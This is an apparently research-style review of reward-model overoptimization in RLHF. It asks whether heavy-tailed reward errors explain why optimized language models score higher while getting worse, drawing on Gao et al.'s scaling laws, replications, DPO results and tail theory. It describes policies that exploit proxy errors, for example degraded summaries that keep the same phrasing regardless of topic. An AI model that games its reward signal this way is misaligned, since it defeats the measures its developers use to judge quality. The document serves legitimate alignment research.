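# Do heavy-tailed reward errors explain the overoptimization curves measured in language models?

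## The question and the competing explanations

People cannot judge every response a language model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgments, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Moderate optimization usually improves the responses, but if it continues for long enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This problem is called reward-model overoptimization.

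The pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed it with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, optimized them to varying degrees against a reward model, and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with lower human preference.

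Researchers disagree about which property of the reward model's errors causes overoptimization. One proposed cause is heavy-tailed errors, where the reward model overrates a few responses so extremely that strong optimization selects them for the error rather than for their quality. Other proposed causes are responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, reward models that are too small or trained on too little data, and consistent biases such as a preference for longer responses.

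### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, updated through 2026) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for passing an automatic check, and they use RLHF for qualities such as style that have no such check.

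The human data are comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, here called the proxy reward, U. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B at σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training then minimizes the average of

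−log σ(U(chosen) − U(rejected))

over all the pairs.

This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. The loss is also almost flat once the chosen response is well ahead. At a lead of 5 it is below 0.01, so increasing the lead to 50 can hardly reduce it further. Comparisons therefore provide much more information about which of two ordinary responses is better than about how high an extreme score should be.

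Developers can optimize against the trained reward model in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy (the language model before optimization) and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most implementations subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

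*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the exact solution to the penalized problem. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. This is exponential tilting with strength λ = 1/β. At λ = 1, if one response scores 3 points above another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 20. Real training only approximates the exact solution.

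### Replacing people with a gold reward

Plotting true quality against the amount of optimization takes a very large number of judgments, because the differences are small and the experimenter has to measure them at many points along the curve. Human judgments are too expensive for this, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

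The gold model's score is the gold reward, V. The gold curve plots the average of V against the amount of optimization, and overoptimization is the part of the curve where gold reward falls while proxy reward still rises. Researchers still use gold models to measure overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When problems have checkable answers, experimenters can use correctness instead of a gold model's score, so V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

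Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up, which uses a gold model in place of human judgment, leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people actually want. They also acknowledged that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, which can hide errors. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers by the same amount, the difference between their scores shows no length bias, though a human reader would notice one.

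### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The standard measure of the amount of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the base policy. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that were rare under π₀. Gao and colleagues treated it as a squared distance and plotted their curves against its square root, d.

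For best-of-n there is a formula, and a short calculation produces it. Rank the base policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which crowds towards u = 1 as n grows. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the result is

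KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Average share of base responses scoring above the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.002% |

Sixty times as many samples thus add only four nats. Gao and colleagues used the two larger values of n, first to choose a formula for the gold curve and then to test it.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeated samples are unlikely, which requires n² times the probability of the most likely response to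 be far below 1. Long free-form answers can meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

Let the calibration curve Q(u) be the average gold reward of the base policy's responses at position u in the same ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the gold reward of best-of-n as the average of Q(u) under the density n·u^(n−1). The gold curve turns down only if Q does, so any explanation has to account for a fall in Q. When n is large, the average depends mostly on Q at the highest scores; at n = 64, about half of the density lies in the top 1%. A reward model can therefore rank nearly all responses well and still do badly under best-of-n.

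### Errors and their tails

Once proxy and gold reward are on a common scale, the error is the difference between them, X = U − V, so that

U = V + X.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary. To put the models on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted each one so that the base policy averaged 0, and rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's labels. The proxy overrates a response when X is positive. Selecting responses for high U selects for both high V and high X, and how much of each it yields depends heavily on how often each takes extreme values.

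Human height has a light tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that the tallest and shortest adult men on record were 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. City populations have a heavy tail. The largest US city had 8 million people in the 2000 census and the smallest town perhaps 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. The difference shows up in sums. Two men with a combined height of 4.2 metres are probably both very tall, whereas two US cities with a combined population of 8.5 million in that census were New York and a far smaller city.

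A random variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Otherwise X is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and the probability of exceeding the mean by more than 3 standard deviations is about 1 in 740, while for 6 standard deviations it is about 1 in a billion. Many heavy tails follow a power law, P(X > x) ~ x^(−ν), where ν is the tail index and a smaller ν means a heavier tail. With ν = 3, doubling x divides the probability by only 8.

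Strictly speaking, a language model's reward cannot be heavy-tailed, because a limited context length allows only finitely many responses, so the reward has a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore calls an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### Four explanations

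The heavy-tailed account treats the proxy reward U as the sum of a response's true quality V and an error X. When V has a light tail and X a heavy one, a very large proxy reward almost always comes from a very large error. If the error is also independent of quality, strong optimization selects responses that are no better than average, and the gold curve falls back towards the base policy's level.

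Distribution shift means that optimized responses differ from those the reward model was trained on, so patterns it learned in training no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model will keep rewarding length beyond the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues gave this example and expected distribution shift to account for most of the decline in their own curves.

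Limited capacity or data is a simpler explanation. A small network cannot fully represent human preferences, and a modest set of comparisons does not fully determine them. Stiennon and colleagues mentioned both limits when they introduced their experiment. Aouad and colleagues have since derived a ceiling on the gain in gold reward, which grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once the number of comparisons sets the ceiling, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm.

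Systematic bias is a consistent tendency to overrate some feature, and length is the best-known example. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it about three quarters of the time.

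These explanations overlap, and the length example fits nearly all of them. A reward model's preference for long answers is a bias. It does the most damage when answers grow longer than any in the training data, which is distribution shift. More comparisons between long answers, or a larger reward model, might have removed it. The resulting errors can have a light or a heavy tail, depending on how fast the score rises with length and how often the base policy writes long answers. Bias, shift and a shortage of data explain where errors come from, while a claim about tails describes the shape of their distribution, whatever the source. Length bias and heavy tails can therefore occur together, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

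The heavy-tailed explanation becomes distinctive and falsifiable when it adds that the error is independent of gold reward. The question is then whether such error is enough to produce the measured curves, and the answer may depend on the optimizer. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed error some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, with gold reward no better than the base policy's. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound that rules out the severe form of this failure for best-of-n, but only for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails and excludes power laws.

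The curves may not require heavy tails. Gao and colleagues showed that if gold reward and error are both normal and independent, gold reward must keep rising with proxy reward. Their measured curves fell, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong, possibly independence rather than normality. Kwa and colleagues, whose theorems are the main support for the heavy-tailed account, found no clear sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they examined. They attributed the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves to dependent error, meaning error whose size or spread varies with gold reward or with features that affect it, and mentioned heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models as a possibility in a footnote. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that dependence can in theory produce a rise and fall even with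 normally distributed scores, provided that wrong answers score lower on average than right ones but vary more.

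## The measured curves

Any explanation of overoptimization has to fit a fairly small body of measurements. Gao and colleagues produced the most detailed set and summarized it with two short formulas, which other researchers have since applied to a different family of training methods. The formulas give predictions well beyond the range of the experiments. The prediction that matters most for the heavy-tailed explanation, that true reward falls back to the base policy's level, may lie beyond that range.

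### How the experiment traced a gold curve

The base policy in the main experiment was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy by best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses, scores them and slightly adjusts the model's weights. They scaled gold reward to a variance of 1, so the curves show gains in standard deviations.

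Best-of-n doesn't need a fresh set of samples for every n. The experimenter draws one pool of N responses to a prompt and sorts it by proxy reward. The response at position i from the bottom wins in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n, where C counts combinations. The average gold reward of best-of-n is therefore

Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] · Vᵢ, summed over i from n to N.

This method takes little compute and gives a smooth curve, but neighbouring points share most of their data, and at n = N the estimate depends on one response per prompt. The estimate is noisiest at the right-hand end of the curve, where a decline would appear.

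The curves average over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the top answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

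They also repeated the experiment with a larger base policy of 6 billion parameters. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The position of the peak therefore seems to depend more on the reward model than on the policy, although they tested only two policy sizes.

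### The two formulas

Write R for the gain in gold reward over the base policy, and α and β for two positive coefficients fitted to each curve. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on a KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues found that

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), and the height there is α²/(4β). The curve is back at the base policy's level when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β, exactly twice the d of the peak. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

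For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. The curve peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β times that d. It returns to the baseline at d = e^(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times the d of the peak.

The two coefficients, α and β, set only the position and height of the peak. Let x be d divided by its value at the peak. Then gold reward, as a fraction of its peak value, is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are.

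| d relative to the peak | KL relative to the peak | Gain left, best-of-n formula | Gain left, reinforcement-learning formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | −195% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | −800% | −155% |

Fitting either formula to a curve with a visible peak therefore fixes where the fitted curve crosses the baseline, even if no data lie near that point. Both formulas are also concave in d (their second derivatives are −2β and −β/d), so each decline keeps getting steeper and has no lower limit, and neither formula can represent a curve that falls and then levels off. This is a problem here because independent heavy-tailed error predicts a gold curve that settles back at the base policy's level.

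Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error. For reinforcement learning they also tried d(α − βd^γ), which adds an exponent γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n formula, and as γ approaches zero the family approaches the logarithmic one. The ratio between the return point and the peak is (1 + γ)^(1/γ), which rises from 2 at γ = 1 to e as γ approaches zero. The best fits had a small γ, so Gao and colleagues dropped the extra parameter and kept the logarithm. They also tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which behaves better near zero but extrapolated substantially worse.

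The rising part of the curves has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues showed that when gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain at a divergence of K nats is at most σ√(2K), which equals √2·σ·d. A gain proportional to d is therefore the fastest initial rise that normal gold rewards allow. The reinforcement-learning formula exceeds this limit near the origin, where R/d grows without bound, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails there because its slope is infinite. The β term has no comparable derivation.

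### What the experiments reached

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a logarithmic formula to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had chosen the logarithmic form partly for how well it extrapolated.

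The best-of-n test used 60 times as many samples, but d rose only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. Under the formula, a curve returns to baseline when d is twice its value at the peak, which takes four times the KL. The test reached a maximum of 10 nats, so a curve that follows the formula could return to baseline within that range only if it had peaked by 2.5 nats, which is about n = 32. A curve that peaked at n = 1,000 would need roughly 50 billion samples per prompt to return to baseline.

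Gao and colleagues describe gold reward rising and then falling. They do not state in their discussion whether any averaged curve ended below the base policy. The algebra shows why a best-of-n experiment of this size might not answer that question for the better proxies, since gold reward peaks late when they are used. They write that the β term implies an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization, but they derive this from the formula rather than from a measurement.

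The formula also can't be exactly true of best-of-n. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the possible response that the proxy scores highest, and that response has a finite gold reward. Every real best-of-n curve must therefore flatten out eventually, perhaps far below the baseline, at it, or above it. The formula has to fail somewhere past 10 nats, but a curve that levels off beyond the range Gao and colleagues measured could still match the formula within that range.

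### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In separate runs, they varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence. At a given divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs, but their gold reward was not measurably better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be quite sensitive to training settings.

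If the result holds more widely, a developer can use the penalty to stop before the peak but not to get a better curve. In theory, exponential tilting is the exact solution to the penalized problem, while the published reinforcement-learning curves show the path PPO took without a penalty. Comparing the two is more reasonable because, in this experiment, runs with and without the penalty gave the same relation between KL and gold reward.

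PPO's own objective discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues noticed that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and said they didn't know why.

### Human judgments

Human judges avoid the problem that a gold model may share mistakes with the proxy. In their summarization experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO against a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and controlled the amount of optimization with the KL penalty weight. Weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting model. The overoptimized policy whose summaries they published was at 250 nats.

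OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that quality peaked when the policy's summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the posters' summaries. Further optimization pushed the policy toward scores that almost no human summary in the dataset had received.

People probably came to like the summaries less than the starting model's, judging by the published samples. Stiennon and colleagues call the late summaries worse, but their discussion gives no figure comparing the most optimized policy with the starting model. In one sample, the summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge is a misspelled run-on with "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" in the middle and "pls halp" at the end. Stiennon and colleagues remark that such summaries still convey the rough gist of the post. The formula for reinforcement learning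 also suggests a fall below the starting level, if it applies here at all. Under the formula, quality returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL of the peak, so a policy at 250 nats would be below that level if the peak came anywhere below about 34 nats. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final policies against later reward models, and labellers liked those policies' summaries better than the posters' own. Those policies were at 14 and 18 nats.

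The samples also use nearly the same phrases in the same order, whether the post is about taking up gymnastics, a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, or unwanted questions about scars. The policy had apparently learned one style that the reward model overrated regardless of topic. That looks more like a systematic error tied to a feature than separate errors on individual responses, although such a feature could give the errors either a light or a heavy tail.

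RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how Anthropic split preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of the models and scored it with both. This design needs neither a gold model nor new human judgments along the curve. A gap between the two scores reveals errors that come from training on one particular half of the data, but not errors that both models share, such as a bias among the labellers.

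### A replication with open models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU.

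They describe the replication as successful, but under best-of-n they found the decline hard to observe with the amount of optimization they could run, so they flipped 25% of the training labels at random to make it easier to see. They also chose to add noise because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. Still, the clearest best-of-n declines in this replication come from proxies trained on deliberately corrupted labels.

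Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Even with clean labels, the gold curves for some of the five turned down under best-of-n, but the curve for the proxy with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not turn down. An average over several proxies can therefore hide declines in some of them, and validation error didn't predict which ones would decline.

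The declines were easier to see with PPO. Removing them with the KL penalty alone required a weight of 0.2, and the final gold reward was then much lower, as one would expect if the penalty stops training before gold reward peaks.

Coste and colleagues estimated the KL on the horizontal axis of their PPO plots as the average of ½(log π/π₀)², which is close to the true divergence only when the policies are similar. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so if they applied the estimate to whole responses, as they write it, a plotted value of 150 means a true divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats. Comparing peak positions across papers therefore requires checking how each paper computed KL.

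### The same shape without a reward model

In 2024 the reinforcement-learning formula turned up in a setting with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model straight on the comparisons. It starts from the formula for exponential tilting and solves for the reward:

U = (1/λ) log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the last term, so the usual reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy. The related methods IPO and SLiC use the same substitution with differently shaped losses.

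Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with all three methods, each at seven penalty weights. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human one, instead of measuring gold reward. Win rates generally rose and then fell as KL increased. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Under loose penalties, the models performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't have caused the decline.

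Rafailov and colleagues then fitted d(α − β log d) to the win rates. This logarithmic formula had half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The fits therefore support using d rather than KL as the horizontal scale, but they don't show which of the two formulas in d is better. A win rate also lies between 0 and 100%, so it can't keep falling indefinitely as both formulas do.

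The result makes the formula less useful as evidence about causes. DPO does not optimize a proxy score from a separate model or train on the policy's own samples, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that its decline may have a different cause from the decline in ordinary RLHF. If the same formula fits both, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, including heavy-tailed reward errors.

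### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on overoptimization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the familiar pattern and tests a correction for it on summarization and chatbot data.

Aouad and colleagues measured gold curves for more recent models. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also applied exponential tilting directly to the same responses, which comes much closer to the exact solution than PPO does. With 8,192 responses per prompt, the tilted policy's KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. The peak gold reward on each curve grew with the number of training comparisons in nearly the same way under both methods.

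Their scaling law concerns those highest points. For each proxy, they took the best gold reward among the values of n they had tried. This is a sensible measure of what a developer could achieve, but it can be calculated whether the curve later falls, flattens or is still rising at n = 8,192, so it doesn't show how many curves turned down. The end of each curve is also less certain than the peak. At n = 8,192, the estimate uses one selected response for each of the 128 prompts. If the gold rewards of those responses vary by about one standard deviation, their average has a standard error of about 0.09, so a small decline over the last few doublings of n would be hard to distinguish from noise.

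How often current reward models produce a decline is therefore still unknown. Neither of these studies measures a rate, and any rate would depend on how far the optimization went. An experimenter who stops at 8 nats would see steady improvement even if the curve peaks at 9.

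## What independent heavy-tailed error predicts

If a reward model's error X is heavy-tailed and independent of gold reward V, the gold curve for best-of-n should end where it started, at the base policy's gold reward. The theory predicts this end point more firmly than the curve's shape at 6 or 10 nats, because the end point depends on little more than the tail of the error, while the position and height of the peak depend on much more.

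### Best-of-n depends only on ranks

The gold reward of best-of-n is the average of the calibration curve Q(u) over the winner's position in the proxy's ranking, which has density n·u^(n−1):

G(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

This formula depends on proxy scores only through their ranking. Replacing every score U with e^U therefore changes nothing, even though it turns a normal distribution of scores into a heavy-tailed one. So the tail of the raw scores isn't enough to predict what best-of-n will do. The tail of X matters because it affects how gold reward varies with rank.

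Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample:

G(n+1) − G(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The factor uⁿ is the probability that the current winner is below position u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new draw is above it. Their product is the chance that the new draw moves the winner past u, and dQ(u) is the change in gold reward at that point. If Q never falls, no part of the integral is negative, so the gold curve can turn down only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n+1), so a decline that starts near n = 100 suggests a fall in Q around the 99th percentile.

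Gui and colleagues prove that G(n) has at most as many turning points as Q. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the same identity in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and stated a stronger theorem, that G(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward. That theorem does not hold in general. It fails, for example, when Q is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Gold reward is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so G(n) turns twice. The theorem does hold when Q has at most one turning point.

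### What an extreme score reveals about quality

A response with gold reward v needs an error of s − v to reach proxy score s. If error and gold reward are independent, the density of V among responses scoring s is proportional to

p_V(v) · p_X(s − v),

where p_V and p_X are the densities of gold reward and error among the base policy's responses. A high score is evidence of quality only if the smaller error that a good response needs is noticeably more likely than the larger error that a bad response needs.

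The slope of the log density measures this. Let ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p_X(t), the rate at which the log density of the error falls at t. Then

p_X(s − v) / p_X(s) = exp(∫ ψ(t) dt), for t from s − v to s.

If ψ approaches a constant λ* for large errors, the right-hand side approaches exp(λ*v). Among responses with extreme scores, V then follows the base policy's distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(λ*v). If λ* = 0, the distribution is unchanged, and if λ* is infinite, only the best responses remain.

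For example, suppose that answers can be checked, and that half of the base policy's answers are correct. Let V be 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The odds that an answer scoring s is correct are then p_X(s − 1) to p_X(s).

| Error distribution | ψ(t) for large t | Correct at s = 4 | Correct at s = 10 | Correct at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | t | 97% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
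| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, ν = 3 | 4/t | 76% | 60% | 51% |

The Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides. With normal error, an explanation of a high score is far more likely if it requires one unit less error. With power-law error, one unit makes little difference, because an error of 99 is only 4% more likely than an error of 100.

### Three tails and three outcomes

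The top of the ranking contains ever higher scores, so these limits carry over to Q near u = 1 and from there to G(n) at large n. For gold reward with a finite range, Gui and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the limit of ψ:

- With normal error, gold reward keeps rising towards its maximum. The approach is slow. When V is correctness, the share of wrong winners falls roughly as exp(−√(2 log n)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the error, and that is slower than any power of n.
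- With Laplace error, gold reward levels off between the baseline and the maximum. The remaining distance shrinks at least geometrically in n, so extra samples soon stop helping.
- With power-law error, gold reward returns to the baseline.

For power-law error they also derive how much of the gain is left at large n:

G(n) − baseline ≈ (ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(V) / s_n.

Here s_n is the error that a single response exceeds with probability 1/n, and Γ is the gamma function, which contributes a factor between 0.88 and 1 when ν is at least 1. Since s_n grows as n^(1/ν), the remaining gain shrinks as n^(−1/ν). Halving it takes 2^ν times as many samples, so the gain shrinks faster with a heavier tail (8 times as many samples for ν = 3) than with a lighter one (1,024 times as many for ν = 10).

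For moderate n, Gui and colleagues evaluate the integral exactly with errors from Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails of index ν. When half of the base policy's answers are correct, gold reward peaks at n = 5 for ν = 1, at n = 11 for ν = 3 and at n = 22 to 24 for ν = 5. The slope ψ rises until the error reaches √ν times its scale and then falls, so as a rule of thumb, Q should peak roughly where errors of that size begin to dominate the ranking. After the peak, gold reward falls more slowly than it rose. For ν = 3, the winner is correct about 66% of the time at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 54% at n = 10,000.

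El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same division using a different method. They studied selecting the top fraction of candidates by a measure equal to the goal plus an independent error. As selection became stricter, the average goal value of the selected candidates reached a plateau if the error was exponential. If the error followed a power law, the average rose and then fell back to its value without selection.

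Their explanation for the fall depends on how far errors overshoot a threshold. When ν = 2.5, errors above 9 average 15, and errors above 10 average 16.7. To reach a proxy score of at least 10, a response with gold reward 1 needs an error of at least 9, and a response with gold reward 0 needs an error of at least 10. The responses that reach it have an average proxy score of 16 if their gold reward is 1 and 16.7 if it is 0. Among high scorers, the worse responses therefore score higher on average. This reversal doesn't occur with exponential errors, because they overshoot every threshold by the same average amount.

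El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of log-normal error, which has a heavy tail that falls faster than any power law. Their numerical calculation showed the goal rising, falling and then rising above its first peak, but they warned that the calculation might be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers log-normal tails and implies that the goal returns to the baseline, so a second rise could not last.

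If ψ never decreases, as with normal or Laplace error, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of gold reward. If ψ decreases anywhere, Q falls for some gold reward that takes only two values. Heavy-tailed error always makes ψ decrease somewhere, but so do some light-tailed errors.

### A rare bonus

Even very rare errors can be enough to cause overoptimization. Suppose the gold reward V is standard normal and the proxy reward equals V, except that with probability 0.001 a response also receives an enormous, heavy-tailed bonus that is independent of its quality.

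If none of the n samples has a bonus, best-of-n picks the truly best response. If at least one does, the largest bonus wins, and the winner's quality is average, which is 0. Gold reward is therefore

G(n) ≈ (0.999)ⁿ × the expected maximum of n standard normals.

| n | KL (nats) | Chance of no bonus | Expected maximum | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 99.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 90.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
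| 1,000 | 5.91 | 36.8% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 7.52 | 0.7% | 3.68 | 0.02 |

The peak is about 2.28, near n = 130. Nearly all of the gain is gone by n = 5,000. The calibration curve climbs steeply through the bottom 99.9% of the ranking and drops to 0 in the top 0.1%.

An ordinary validation test would hardly reveal the problem. About 0.2% of random pairs contain one response with a bonus, and the proxy misranks half of those, so it ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly.

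The spread of the bonuses matters as well as their size. If every bonus were the same, the proxy would still rank the responses with a bonus correctly among themselves. Gold reward would fall to about 0.9 near n = 2,500 and then recover to about 1.1 at n = 5,000, where the winner is the best of roughly five such responses. Because a fixed bonus is bounded, the error has a light tail. A decline over a limited range therefore doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, even when error is independent of quality.

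Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if a fraction η of responses have errors drawn from a power-law distribution and the rest from a normal or Laplace one, gold reward eventually returns to the baseline, however small η is. But at any given n, the gold curve differs from the curve without power-law errors by at most n·η times the range of gold reward. With η = 0.00001 and n = 1,000, the difference is at most 1% of that range. An experiment with a finite number of samples therefore cannot rule out a later return to the baseline.

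### How soon the decline appears

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings. They combined three distributions of gold reward with nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and gold reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses and traced the gold curve up to n = 512, or 5.2 nats. They counted a decline only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to n = 512 lay above zero.

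In the 54 settings with uniformly distributed gold reward, which meet the theorem's assumptions, gold reward never declined under normal or Laplace error. Under Student's t error with ν of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, it declined at all six correlations. With ν = 10 the results were borderline, and with ν = 30 gold reward kept rising up to n = 512.

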